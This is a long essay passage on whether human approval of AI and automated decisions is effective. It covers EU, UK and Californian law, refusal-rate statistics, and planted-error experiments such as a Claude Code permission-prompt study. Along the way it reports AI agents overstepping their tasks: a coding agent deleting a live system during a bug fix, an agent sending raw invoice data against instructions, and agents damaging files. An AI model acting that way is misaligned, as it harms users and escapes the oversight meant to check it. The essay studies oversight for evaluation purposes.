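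Consent can also be too broad. A user who agrees to a coding agent's command and turns off further questions about similar ones has approved commands that do not yet exist. The same thing happens when a person agrees to a goal and leaves the method to the agent. *Signals in the Noise* recounts a December 2025 incident in which a coding agent at Amazon Web Services received a routine bug to fix. Whoever set the task had agreed to a repair, but the agent deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a thirteen-hour outage.

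A delay between approval and action can cause the same problem less visibly. If a benefits officer signs a decision on Monday and the system updates the applicant's income on Tuesday, the payment may go out on Wednesday under the officer's signature but for an amount the officer did not approve.

The Queen objected only to arbitrary alterations, and an approval step can likewise allow some changes. A file need not go back to the officer when a misspelt street name is corrected, but it should when the amount is changed. To check this, an inspector needs exact records of what the approver saw when agreeing and what the system then did, rather than summaries written by the system.

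### Attention and skill

An approver with good evidence, enough time and a secure position may still fail to refuse because they have stopped paying attention or no longer know the work well enough. Mitchell and colleagues argue that AI agents cause both problems. The more an agent does, the less practice its overseer gets and the less prepared they are when something goes wrong. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem among industrial operators in 1983 as an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues go further and say that "oversight degrades the overseer".

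Their position paper reports no experiment of its own, so its conclusions are only as strong as the studies it draws on. Those studies support the claim about attention fairly well. Agents repeatedly interrupt users to ask for permission, and users develop approval fatigue, paying less attention as the requests mount up. A related problem is automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's suggestion even when other evidence contradicts it. Sterz and colleagues note that this bias is most likely with a reliable system, where it is rational to turn to other work.

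The evidence on skill is less direct. Mitchell and colleagues cite early findings of reduced brain connectivity in people who wrote essays with a language model, but writing an essay differs from approving a decision. Gaube and colleagues cite a more relevant observational study of colonoscopy, by Krzysztof Budzyń and others (2025). Doctors in Poland found precancerous growths in 28.4% of unassisted examinations before their clinics introduced AI, and in 22.4% of unassisted examinations afterwards. Other changes over the same period may have contributed to the drop, and these doctors used AI as an assistant rather than merely signing its conclusions. Approvers who only sign get even less practice, so it is reasonable to infer that their skill would also decline, but these studies do not demonstrate that.

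Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. A tired approver agrees to a confident, easily skimmed proposal. The developer counts the approval as a success and trains the system on it, and the system then produces more proposals of that sort, which are even easier to approve without thought. Each step is plausible, but the loop depends on the developer using approvals in training or evaluation, and an inspector can ask whether it does. If the benefits office never sends its approvals back to the developer, the officer's tiredness cannot affect the system in this way.

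They consider the objection that people will adapt, just as people learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for the user to judge, whereas an agent asks permission to act, often in the middle of a long plan that the user must keep in mind. This explains why adapting may be harder, but not why it would be impossible.

Some evidence also suggests that people ration their attention sensibly. Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked an AI's work more or less closely depending on the stakes, the time they had, their interest in the task and their confidence in the system, so reduced checking was not always blind trust. But some did not notice at the time that their checking had lapsed, and some kept interacting with the AI without thinking about what it produced. Experts interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* described a slower process,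 in which operators of useful agents lose track of what the agents have done and hand over decisions they never meant to delegate.

The amount of clicking and typing is therefore a poor guide to whether an approver is paying attention. It is more informative to ask how many requests arrive in an hour, how long a shift lasts, and when the approver last decided a case without the system. The last question matters most for new staff. An officer who decided benefit claims by hand for ten years has skills that may fade, but one who joined after the AI system arrived may never have acquired them.

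## Checking the approval step against the law

The removal test sorts approval steps by whether they change outcomes or acceptance. A step that changes neither may still be useful to the organisation that runs it, because a human signature can change which legal rules apply to a decision. In the European Union, the main such rule is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which restricts decisions that a computer makes alone. An organisation may hope to avoid this restriction by having somebody sign.

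### What a signature is worth under Article 22

Article 22 applies when there is a decision, it is "based solely on automated processing", and it has legal effects on a person or affects them in a similarly significant way. A refused benefit easily meets the first and third conditions, so whether the article applies to the benefits office depends almost entirely on the word "solely".

The EU's highest court, the Court of Justice (CJEU), reads Article 22 as a prohibition that applies even if nobody complains. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by a law with suitable safeguards, or made with the person's explicit consent. Even then, people must be able to get a human to intervene, give their own view and contest the decision.

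If a decision is not solely automated, the organisation does not need these exceptions or have to provide these safeguards. It may also avoid explaining the system's logic to the people affected. *Humanwashing* points out that the public could therefore know very little about precisely those systems that involve a human. If the officer's eighteen-second signature counts as human involvement, a refused applicant may have no right under the GDPR to learn how the system weighed their income.

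The EU's data protection authorities anticipated this in guidelines they revised in February 2018. Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot avoid Article 22 by fabricating human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. Someone who routinely applies a computer's assessment without influencing the result does not count as human involvement. The guidelines do not bind courts, but two sets of rulings in 2023 reached similar conclusions through different reasoning.

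### The SCHUFA ruling

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells lenders a score that estimates how likely a person is to repay. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after SCHUFA gave it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to send her her data and delete entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It added that its customers made the actual decisions.

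In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the CJEU held that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The referring German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". The CJEU feared that a narrower reading would let companies circumvent Article 22, because the agency would only be preparing a decision, and the bank making it would generally not have the information the applicant needed. Producing such scores is therefore prohibited unless an exception applies.

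The court did not examine what bank employees did with the scores. It held, in effect, that the decision was already made when the score reached the bank, so a later signature could not make it a human decision. This conclusion rested on a finding of fact about how closely banks followed the scores (Verfassungsblog, 2023).

This reasoning could also apply to careful reviewers of an accurate system. If an outside company produced the benefits office's recommendations and the officer changed only six of them a day, a court could well treat the recommendations as the decisions. The ruling less clearly covers an office that runs its own system, since the CJEU stressed that three parties were involved.

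### The Uber and Ola rulings

Eight months earlier, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal had examined the reviewers themselves, in a case about four drivers whose accounts Uber had closed for alleged fraud. Three worked in the UK and one in Portugal, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre.

Uber described a review process that looked sound on paper. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, a law firm's account of the case, software first checked for signs of fraud using dozens of rules. Two members of a risk team then made the final decision, and under internal protocols they had to consider facts beyond the software's findings. The Dutch law firm De Clercq adds that their decision had to be unanimous. The lower court accepted this description as "meaningful human intervention".

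The appeal court found that Uber had not shown the reviews to be "much more than a purely symbolic act", in the translation from WageIndicator's *April 2023*. Uber offered no examples or figures for cases in which the team had contacted a blocked driver and used the conversation to decide whether to close the account. The court held that the decisions about three of the four drivers were solely automated and broke Article 22. Uber had interviewed the fourth driver before closing the account, and the court found it plausible that a human had really intervened.

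The court therefore judged each decision separately, even though all four drivers had supposedly gone through the same process. This suggests that the 90 files an officer at the benefits office reads properly could fall outside Article 22, while the other 1,110 fall within it. A procedure that describes careful review would not settle whether Article 22 applies to a particular file.

The interview is better evidence that a human was involved than that the oversight was effective, because the reviewers could have spoken to the driver and then followed the software anyway. To find out whether the interviews changed anything, an inspector would need to know how many ended with the driver keeping the account.

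In two linked cases, drivers for Uber and for Ola, another ride-hailing company, wanted to know how the companies' algorithms worked. The requests against Ola covered a fraud probability score, an "earning profile" and the allocation of rides. The court asked whether each process was solely automated and significantly affected drivers, and found that several met both conditions. Both companies argued that an explanation would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters, but the court thought withholding everything was disproportionate (Fountain Court 2023, a note by a barrister who had advised the drivers' lawyer).

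*Leg het me nog één keer uit* (Metikoš, 2023), a Dutch commentary on the three rulings, explains that drivers were entitled to learn from the companies which factors the system considered and roughly how much each weighed, in enough detail to understand the reasons for a decision. But the court limited this right to solely automated decisions, so a driver whose case a human had genuinely reviewed could not claim it, even if the decision relied mostly on an algorithm. Metikoš prefers the broader view that the Austrian data protection authority took in 2020, when it granted such a request although the decision was not solely automated.

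The largest penalty so far under Article 22 concerned decisions with no human approver. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers between 2018 and 2022. *Automated decisions* (2026), published by CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case, gives the reason as a "complete absence of human intervention". Uber has appealed and told Reuters that its policies include human reviews (*Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*).

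The authority's deputy chair said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026). A company guided only by this statement might hire a few people to click "approve", which would probably fail under the Amsterdam rulings.

Article 22 could change, so an inspector should check which text is in force. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting it as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. An early compromise text among the member states dropped the change, according to EDRi's *The Digital Omnibus*. By June 2026 the package's AI amendments were well ahead of its data protection amendments, and Truth on the Market's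 *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) described the two as having "diverged sharply".

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires the builders of high-risk systems to make effective human oversight possible, whereas the application of Article 22 of the GDPR depends on whether a human was really involved in a decision. The oversight is meant to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. High-risk systems include those that public authorities use to assess people's eligibility for benefits.

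Under Article 14(4), the builder must supply the system in such a way that, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people overseeing it can do the following:

- **(a) Understand and monitor it.** They must be able to grasp the system's capacities and limits and to notice when it behaves abnormally. The benefits officer would need to know, for example, that it sometimes misreads payslips.
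- **(b) Stay aware of automation bias.** The Act uses this term, and stresses the danger in systems that recommend decisions to people. Awareness is a modest requirement, since an officer can know all about the bias and still have only eighteen seconds.
- **(c) Interpret its output correctly.** An officer who sees "risk: 0.7" must be able to find out what the number measures.
- **(d) Disregard, override or reverse its output.** They must also be free not to use the system in a particular case. For an approver, this is the power to refuse.
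- **(e) Interrupt it.** A stop button or similar procedure must bring the system to a safe halt. An officer who can reject one decision at a time does not necessarily have this power.

Article 14(5) goes further by requiring a true approval step for systems that identify people remotely from biometric data such as their faces. Nobody may act on an identification until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, with some exceptions in policing and border control. Adding a second person helps only if that person looks at the evidence independently. Uber's process also needed two people to agree, but the Amsterdam court found no proof that their review was more than symbolic.

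Article 26 of the Act requires the deployer, the organisation that uses the system, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to give them the necessary support. A manager who gives an officer the right to refuse but punishes refusals would struggle to show that the officer has the necessary authority.

These duties do not yet apply. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, as the law firm Steptoe notes, but the Digital Omnibus postponed them. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to the high-risk uses that the Act lists, including benefit decisions, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Late technical standards were one reason for the delay. In 2023, the Commission had asked the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC for standards that include measures and procedures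 for human oversight. Their draft on the subject, prEN 18229-1, also covers logging and transparency.

Article 86 of the AI Act reduces the legal advantage of a nominal approval by giving affected people a right to an explanation. Metikoš had criticised the Commission's original proposal for lacking this right. It covers significant decisions that a deployer bases on the output of most listed high-risk systems, whether or not a human also took part. A refused applicant could use it to find out what role the system played, even if an officer had signed the decision.

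A human role can still help a company keep its system out of the high-risk category. A system on the high-risk list is not treated as high-risk if it does not materially influence decisions, for instance because it only does preparatory work for a human assessor. This exception does not cover systems that profile people, such as the benefits system. For other systems, an inspector should compare the claim that a human does the real assessment with the time and evidence that the human has.

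### The UK and California

The UK kept the GDPR's Article 22 after leaving the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision is now solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The Act does not define "meaningful", but anyone judging whether human involvement meets that test must consider how far profiling produced the decision. Ministers can make regulations about what counts.

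The Act allows full automation in far more cases than the old law did, except where a decision uses sensitive data such as health records. People affected by a significant automated decision must still be able to learn about it, comment on it, obtain human intervention and contest it. A British organisation therefore has less reason than an EU one to appoint a nominal approver, because it can often automate openly. But it could still use nominal approval to avoid providing these safeguards.

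The UK data protection regulator's guidance on AI, which predates the Act, explains "meaningful" in more detail. Reviewers must have real influence, including the authority and competence to go against a recommendation. They should weigh the recommendation, look at all the available data and consider other relevant factors. If they routinely agree with the system and cannot show that they assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated.

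California's privacy regulator adopted rules on automated decision-making technology in 2025. Businesses that use such technology for significant decisions, including those about jobs, loans and housing, must comply from January 1, 2027. The rules apply only if the technology replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, which means that no human is involved in the required sense. A human reviewer must:

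1. know how to interpret and use the technology's output,
2. review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to the decision, and
3. have the authority to make or change the decision on the basis of that analysis.

This is the clearest of the four definitions, and an inspector could use it almost unchanged as a checklist. But it is narrower than the SCHUFA ruling. Earlier drafts covered technology whose output was a key factor in a human's decision, but the regulator removed that part. A Californian lender that followed a score almost every time could stay outside the rules if its staff really analysed each file. The rules also apply only to businesses, so they would not cover a public benefits office.

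### What the rules cover

The four regimes overlap on authority and information, but none sets a requirement for time:

| Regime | Information | Time | Authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, with its guidelines | All the relevant data | Not covered | To change the decision |
| EU AI Act | The system's limits and the meaning of its output | Not covered, unless it is part of "necessary support" | To override the output, and to stop the system |
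| UK Act, with earlier guidance | All the available data, in the guidance only | Not covered | To go against the recommendation, in the guidance only |
| California | The output and other relevant information | Not covered | To make or change the decision |

Time is the easiest of the three to measure, so its absence is surprising. An inspector can usually infer a time requirement from the other duties. The benefits officer, for example, cannot consider all the relevant data or analyse the output in eighteen seconds. But an organisation can dispute how long a proper reading takes, and staff could easily meet a minimum time by leaving files open on the screen.

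A larger weakness is that the rules mainly concern whether approvers can intervene, and almost nothing in them requires proof that approvers catch errors. Article 14(4) requires that overseers be "enabled" to do the things it lists, and a builder could enable an officer to do all of them without the officer ever stopping a wrong decision. The AI Act requires builders to test the accuracy of their systems but has no matching requirement for the people who oversee them.

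Legislators and regulators had reasons for this. The AI Act covers systems for tasks as different as exam marking and border control, so Article 14 makes oversight depend on the risk, the system's autonomy and the context, and leaves the detail to standards. The British government wanted to be able to adapt the meaning of human involvement as technology changes, so ministers can alter it by regulation. California's regulator cut back its drafts after businesses complained about their breadth and cost, and said the changes would make the rules simpler to implement.

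These are good reasons not to write a single catch rate into a general law, but they are not reasons to exempt a deployer from measuring its own. Measuring costs money and requires someone who knows the right answer to enough cases to recognise an error. An office that makes 1,200 decisions a day could afford to check a small sample, though a small firm that makes twenty a year would learn little from doing so.

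The GDPR offers a partial way round the problem. Organisations must be able to demonstrate that they comply with its principles, and Uber lost in Amsterdam when that evidence was missing. But figures showing that reviewers changed decisions would not prove that they caught errors. If Uber's team had reinstated ten drivers who had committed fraud, the company could have shown the court that humans influenced the decisions, even though their review had made things worse. The UK regulator's audit material suggests a more direct check, a form of planted-error test in which organisations give reviewers deliberately misleading data.

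### Documents to demand

An inspector does not have to wait for the AI Act's duties to apply before asking for evidence. These documents would show whether an approval step has more than a signature behind it:

- The data protection impact assessment, which the EU guidelines expect to record how far humans take part in a decision and at what stage.
- The builder's instructions on human oversight, with the names, training records and written powers of the approvers.
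- Logs for a sample of decisions, including what the approver opened and for how long, and the number of decisions each approver handles in an hour.
- Figures and examples of proposals that approvers changed, with their reasons. Uber could not produce evidence of this kind.
- The letters and privacy notices that tell people a human reviews their case, for comparison with the logs.
- The results of any test in which approvers received proposals that the organisation knew to be wrong.

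## Measuring whether the approval stops bad actions

Even in an organisation that meets every legal requirement, an approver with the information, time and authority to refuse can still let bad actions through. Checking for this requires tracking what happens to the proposals that deserve refusal. The refusal rate is the easiest figure to obtain, since any log of approvals contains it, but it is a poor guide to how those proposals were handled.

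### What a refusal rate can show

A refusal rate adds together the bad proposals an approver stops and the sound ones the approver rejects by mistake. Suppose a share *p* of all proposals is bad. The approver refuses a share *c* of the bad ones (the catch rate) and a share *f* of the sound ones (the false-refusal rate). Then:

refusal rate = *p* × *c* + (1 − *p*) × *f*

Suppose the benefits officer changes six decisions on a day when the system makes 24 errors. The officer caught a quarter of the errors if all six decisions were wrong, but caught none and did some harm if all six were sound. The log shows six changes in both cases. This means the officer caught at most six errors, but that maximum is useful only to someone who knows roughly how many errors the system made, since six could be a quarter of them or all of them.

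A low refusal rate could therefore result from either an inattentive approver or an excellent system. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners decide what to permit, adds that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or pressure to keep moving rather than growing trust.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts. An earlier post, *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, gave 93%. Anthropic takes the higher figure as a sign that many users approve by reflex, though it concedes that most of the commands are probably safe. The same users reject 39% of the whole plans Claude presents, so they are evidently willing to refuse when they have something substantial to consider. But sending back a plan is also a normal way to ask for a different design, so the 39% doesn't measure how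 often users catch bad actions either.

The 3% also excludes every command that users have stopped reviewing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt, and a quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips permission checks. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analysed 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. The user had switched to automatic approval in 80 of these, and the prompt was too uninformative to judge in 31 (some reports involved both). These reports cannot show how many accidents approval prevented, but they give an inspector reason to count the actions that never reach an approver.

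### When the proposer expects a refusal

People may hold back proposals they expect an approver to refuse, as the government of New South Wales did when it let its bill lapse in 1980. An approval step that deterred every bad proposal would have a refusal rate of zero and would still be efficient in Bagehot's sense. Approval can also lead to more bad proposals, if builders test less because a human will sign.

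Claude Code has a related mechanism that starts with an actual refusal. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer path without circumventing the block. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the software prompts the human. If the agent responds as intended, one refusal could lead it to replace a dangerous approach with forty harmless commands. The refusal rate in the log would then be about 2.4%, even though the refusal changed the course of the whole session.

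To measure anticipated refusal, an investigator has to vary what the proposer expects, because the effect doesn't show up in how approvers treat the proposals they receive. A developer could give an agent the same hundred tasks twice, telling it once that a person will review every action and once that nobody will, and count the dangerous proposals each time. The benefits office could run a similar test on the team that builds its system, provided a separate group checked the decisions that went out unsigned.

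### Planting known errors

A planted-error test mixes a known bad proposal in with ordinary ones and records whether the approver stops it. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that judging whether a machine has swayed a reviewer requires knowing the right decision. Whoever plants the error knows this in advance, so the test avoids the problem. The method suits factual mistakes, such as a misread payslip, better than questions of fairness, on which experts may disagree.

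The test measures how often the officer catches planted errors, but not how often the officer refuses actions that should be approved. An officer who refused everything would catch every planted error, so the office also needs a second expert to decide a sample of ordinary cases independently.

The test also needs enough planted errors to estimate the catch rate usefully. If the benefits office planted ten a day for twenty working days and the officer caught 30 of the 200, the measured catch rate would be 15%, and the true rate would probably be between about 10% and 20%. If the officer missed all of 60 planted errors, the true rate would probably be below 5%. Five or six planted errors would distinguish only a very good officer from a very bad one.

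An organisation could get almost any result it wanted by planting easy or difficult errors. In *Looks Fine to Me*, 36 programmers worked with a coding agent that sometimes produced hidden defects, and the share of defects they fixed ranged from 8% on one task to 75% on another. Planting mistakes the system has really made would make the test fairer, although the organisation knows only about the mistakes that somebody noticed. Staff must also be able to intercept each planted decision before it affects anyone.

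Approvers who know about the test may pay more attention. That would inflate the result of an occasional test, but in a permanent programme the extra attention would be a benefit.

### The Claude Code study

In August 2026 Anthropic published a planted-error test of human approval in Claude Code. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for the study. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it never ran anything dangerous.

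The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6%. The automatic classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports that the classifier blocked 800 commands that a person approved, while people stopped only 6 that the classifier allowed. The remaining numbers follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person refused** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
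| **Person approved** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

We can apply Bagehot's removal test to these figures. Without the classifier, the human approver makes a modest difference, since removing them would leave 143 more dangerous commands uncaught. With the classifier in place, the same approver doing the same work makes almost no difference, since removing them would leave only 6 more uncaught, or about 0.6% of the dangerous commands.

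People caught few of the commands that the classifier missed, which weakens the case for keeping them as a second check. They stopped 6 of the 116 commands it allowed (5%), compared with 15% of those it blocked. If people's catches had been unrelated to the classifier's, people would have stopped about 16 of the 116. Six cases are too few for a precise estimate, but people and the classifier seem to have had trouble with many of the same commands.

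The calculation assumes that people would review actions the same way if a classifier were also checking them. They might pay less attention, knowing they were not the only check. But testers stopped about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat, so people might also do better if they saw only the few actions that the classifier could not settle.

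This fall is consistent with approval fatigue, but it does not show that individual testers got worse, because each tester saw one dangerous command and the two percentages come from different testers. Those who reached a fiftieth prompt may have clicked faster from the start.

The setting was also artificial, because the testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose, which probably made them less careful than a programmer whose database was at risk. Anthropic also had a product to promote, since it published the results while announcing that the classifier would become the default for most subscribers. The programmer Simon Willison (2026) accepted that the classifier is better than constantly asking people for approval, but pointed out in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* that 11% of the dangerous commands would still have got through.

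A test made up only of dangerous commands cannot show how often the classifier blocks safe ones. Anthropic's earlier post reports that an older version blocked 0.4% of benign actions in a sample of 10,000 tool calls by the company's own staff. It also missed 17% of 52 real actions in which the agent had gone beyond what the user wanted. That sample is small, and it over-represents actions that people notice, because some came from sessions in which an employee had refused. Anthropic wrote that switching to the classifier is "arguably a regression" for someone who carefully reviews every action. The August study measured typical approvers rather than the most careful ones.

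Anthropic also had a model grade the harm in real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the sessions in which users approved actions manually, 6.3% contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of sessions that used the classifier. This supports the experiment only weakly, because users chose their own mode and those who approved actions manually may have been doing riskier work.

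### What the rates mean when danger is rare

Suppose that 10 of 10,000 approval prompts are for dangerous commands. People who stop 13.6% of dangerous commands would catch one or two of them. If the same people refused 3% of all prompts, as Claude Code users do, they would refuse 300. At least 298 of those refusals would be of commands that were not dangerous, although the users may have had other good reasons to reject them. A manager who saw 300 refusals in the log might conclude that the approvers were vigilant.

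The classifier would stop about nine of the ten. If it also blocked 0.4% of the safe commands, it would block about 40 of them, so roughly four of every five blocks would be mistakes. This calculation is rough because the two rates come from different versions and samples. Most of these mistakes would do little harm, since the agent can usually try another way.

The same arithmetic applies to Anthropic's statistic about a customer, the payroll company Gusto. About 10% of Gusto's sessions include at least one block, which Anthropic presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. But this is another refusal rate, and it would be much the same if most of the blocks were mistaken.

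### Experiments by other researchers

Other recent experiments found higher catch rates than Anthropic did. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, asked 113 people from outside the software industry to supervise an agent through a simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond the assigned task. People asked to approve or block each action blocked 59.6% of those that went beyond the task and allowed 94.1% of those the task required.

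Results for individual actions varied widely around the average. Of these participants, 88% allowed an unrequested call to the airport to confirm a flight, but only 21% allowed a public post saying the user was travelling. Many probably did not consider the call bad, even though it was outside the task. A catch rate therefore depends on whose definition of "bad" the experiment uses.

Yan also tested whether people would do better if they set rules in advance. For each of four kinds of action, they could tell the agent to go ahead, ask first or never do it. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules, then approved 133 of the 199 overreaching actions that the agent asked them about. They saw fewer prompts than people who had to approve every action, but they also blocked less. Participants in every group reported a high sense of control, so asking approvers whether they feel in control can't replace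 testing them.

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, studied actions that look harmless in isolation. In their main example, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. The agent copies raw invoice rows into a file and then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are both acceptable, and the approval prompt does not show what is in the file. Eighty volunteers each judged 12 proposals, half of them bad. They stopped 45% of the bad ones with a conventional prompt and 75.8% with a display that connected the file's history to the user's original instruction.

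In *Looks Fine to Me*, the programmers fixed 28 of the 71 hidden defects, or 39%. In 34 of the 43 cases where they missed one, they rated their confidence at four or five out of five. The defects were hard to spot because the code passed the checks that participants could see.

| Study and arrangement | Share of items that were bad | Bad items stopped | Sound items refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, permission prompts | One prompt in each session | 13.6% | No figure |
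| Yan, approval of every action | 7 of 18 | 59.6% | 5.9% |
| Hossain and colleagues, conventional prompt | 6 of 12 | 45.0% | 8.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, organised evidence | 6 of 12 | 75.8% | 14.2% |
| *Looks Fine to Me*, hidden defects | 2 of 6 tasks, with visible defects in another 2 | 39.4% | No figure |

The studies differed most obviously in how common the bad items were. People who find something wrong with every second or third proposal have a reason to keep looking, whereas Anthropic's testers might see dozens of ordinary prompts before the dangerous one. The studies also differed in their participants, their tasks and how clearly they described each action, so nobody can attribute the whole gap to rarity.

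Even a good result from such an experiment may not carry over to a workplace where errors are rare. If people using Hossain and colleagues' best display stopped bad proposals and refused sound ones at the same rates over 10,000 proposals, 10 of them bad, they would stop seven or eight of the bad ones but refuse about 1,400 sound ones. No office would tolerate that many refusals for long, so the approvers would probably start refusing fewer proposals, and would then stop fewer bad ones too. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) argues more broadly that controlled studies of oversight mostly use artificial verification tasks, which leaves a gap between the research and what overseers do at work.

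### Refusing good advice

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) illustrates automation bias with a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people checked labels suggested by an AI system. They were less likely to correct an error if correcting it took extra effort, or if they viewed AI favourably.

But people also reject suggestions that are right. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public, and found that both groups discounted correct AI advice more often than they switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), an experiment with pathologists, automation bias in its purest form occurred in about 7% of cases. The pathologists were reluctant to accept suggestions, right or wrong, that contradicted their first assessment. An organisation that responded to a low refusal rate by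 telling approvers to refuse more could easily lead them to reject more correct suggestions.

An experiment by the European Commission's Joint Research Centre shows how frequent refusals can fail to protect anyone. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in 2023 (*Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*). Each chose one applicant for a job or a loan from each of 12 pairs. Some decided alone, while others received recommendations from either a "generic" AI that took gender and nationality into account and strongly favoured men, or a "fair" AI that ignored both.

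When the AI's output clearly favoured one applicant, the professionals chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They were no more likely to follow the fair AI than the discriminatory generic one. Professionals working alone tended to favour women. With the generic AI they favoured men, and with the fair AI the gender gap disappeared but a nationality bias remained. Human review therefore did not remove the discrimination that the generic AI introduced, although the refusal rate in a log would have made the review look effective.

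The participants' own preferences influenced their choices about equally with and without AI. In follow-up interviews, participants put their company's interests ahead of their own view of fairness and asked for guidance on when to override a recommendation. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) recommends giving decision-makers this guidance, along with data on their own performance. The hiring task was a simulation in which an applicant's "performance" meant adding up numbers, so these effects could be quite different in size in real recruitment.

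### Refusal rates in public systems

One well-known refusal rate comes from VioGén, the software Spanish police use to score a woman's risk of further abuse after she reports violence by a partner or former partner. An officer enters her answers to a questionnaire, and the score helps determine what protection she receives. AlgorithmWatch's *In Spain, the VioGén algorithm attempts to forecast gender violence* (2020) reported that officers could raise the score by hand, but that a 2014 study had found they kept the automatic result in 95% of cases. Eticas' *The External Audit of the VioGén System* (2022) relied on the same study. Officials again gave a figure of about 95% in 2024.

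Eticas concluded that officers were delegating their judgement to the system. The audit also describes the figure as the share of officers who left the score alone, which is different from the share of scores left alone. If a few officers made all the changes to the 5% of scores that were altered, most of their colleagues may never have used the power. An inspector would want to know how often each officer altered scores.

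The outcomes are more informative than the acceptance rate. The New York Times' *An algorithm told police she was safe then her husband killed her* (2024) examined a judicial review of 98 homicides and found the system had scored 55 of the victims as facing negligible or low risk. Officers had evidently not corrected these scores, or not by enough. But in November 2024 about 85% of women with active cases had a score that indicated little risk, compared with 56% of the victims in the review. Although the two figures cover different periods, they suggest the scores contained some information, and an officer who ignored them could have done worse.

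One could judge the officers by comparing women whose scores they raised with similar women whose scores they left alone. If the officers chose well, the first group should have been in more danger. But a higher score brings more protection, which may prevent the attack that would have shown the officer was right. Planted files would avoid this problem because the right answers are known beforehand.

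VioGén has changed since the 2014 study. In March 2019 it gained a second calculation, for lethal attacks, that can automatically raise the risk score. The New York Times' *Spain overhauls domestic violence system after criticism* (2025) reports that the software can no longer label a woman as facing no risk and that officers must enter more information. These reforms mainly changed how the system produces a score, so the old 95% figure should not be used to measure how officers treat the new scores.

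American judges refuse much more often. According to *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on AI in the courts, judges in one study followed a risk assessment tool's recommendations 70% of the time. More refusals did not generally improve decisions. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, cites evidence from several US jurisdictions that judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which increased detention. Judges also often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score. Green concludes that the government should improve or stop using any algorithm that needs many human overrides to be acceptable.

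### Where human review improved results

An approval step improves results only if the person and the system together do better than the system would alone. Many experiments instead compare people with and without AI advice. *Man and machine* discusses a 2019 study by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which algorithmic advice made people's predictions more accurate, but still significantly less accurate than the algorithm's own. The pathology experiment also found that AI improved performance in general, but this does not show that the pathologists improved on the AI.

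Some reviewers pass the stricter test. *Man and machine* reports a 2025 study in which a subset of judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. Additional information helped a statistical model predict these judges' decisions, but not the decisions of judges who did worse than the algorithm. This suggests that the better judges made good use of information that the others used badly or ignored. An average for the whole court would have hidden the better judges' performance. Green also cites an evaluation of a child welfare screening tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors.

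The experiment by Hossain and colleagues added information in steps, which shows more clearly what helped. Reviewers approved 55% of the bad proposals when they saw a short description, and 43.3% when they also saw the exact details of the action. Adding the user's original instruction and a full history reduced this to 32.5%. Reorganising the same facts around the consequence of the action reduced it to 24.2%, although this last difference was small enough to be due to chance. Most of the benefit came from adding the evidence rather than from reorganising it. Reading the evidence raised the median decision time from 16 seconds to 33.

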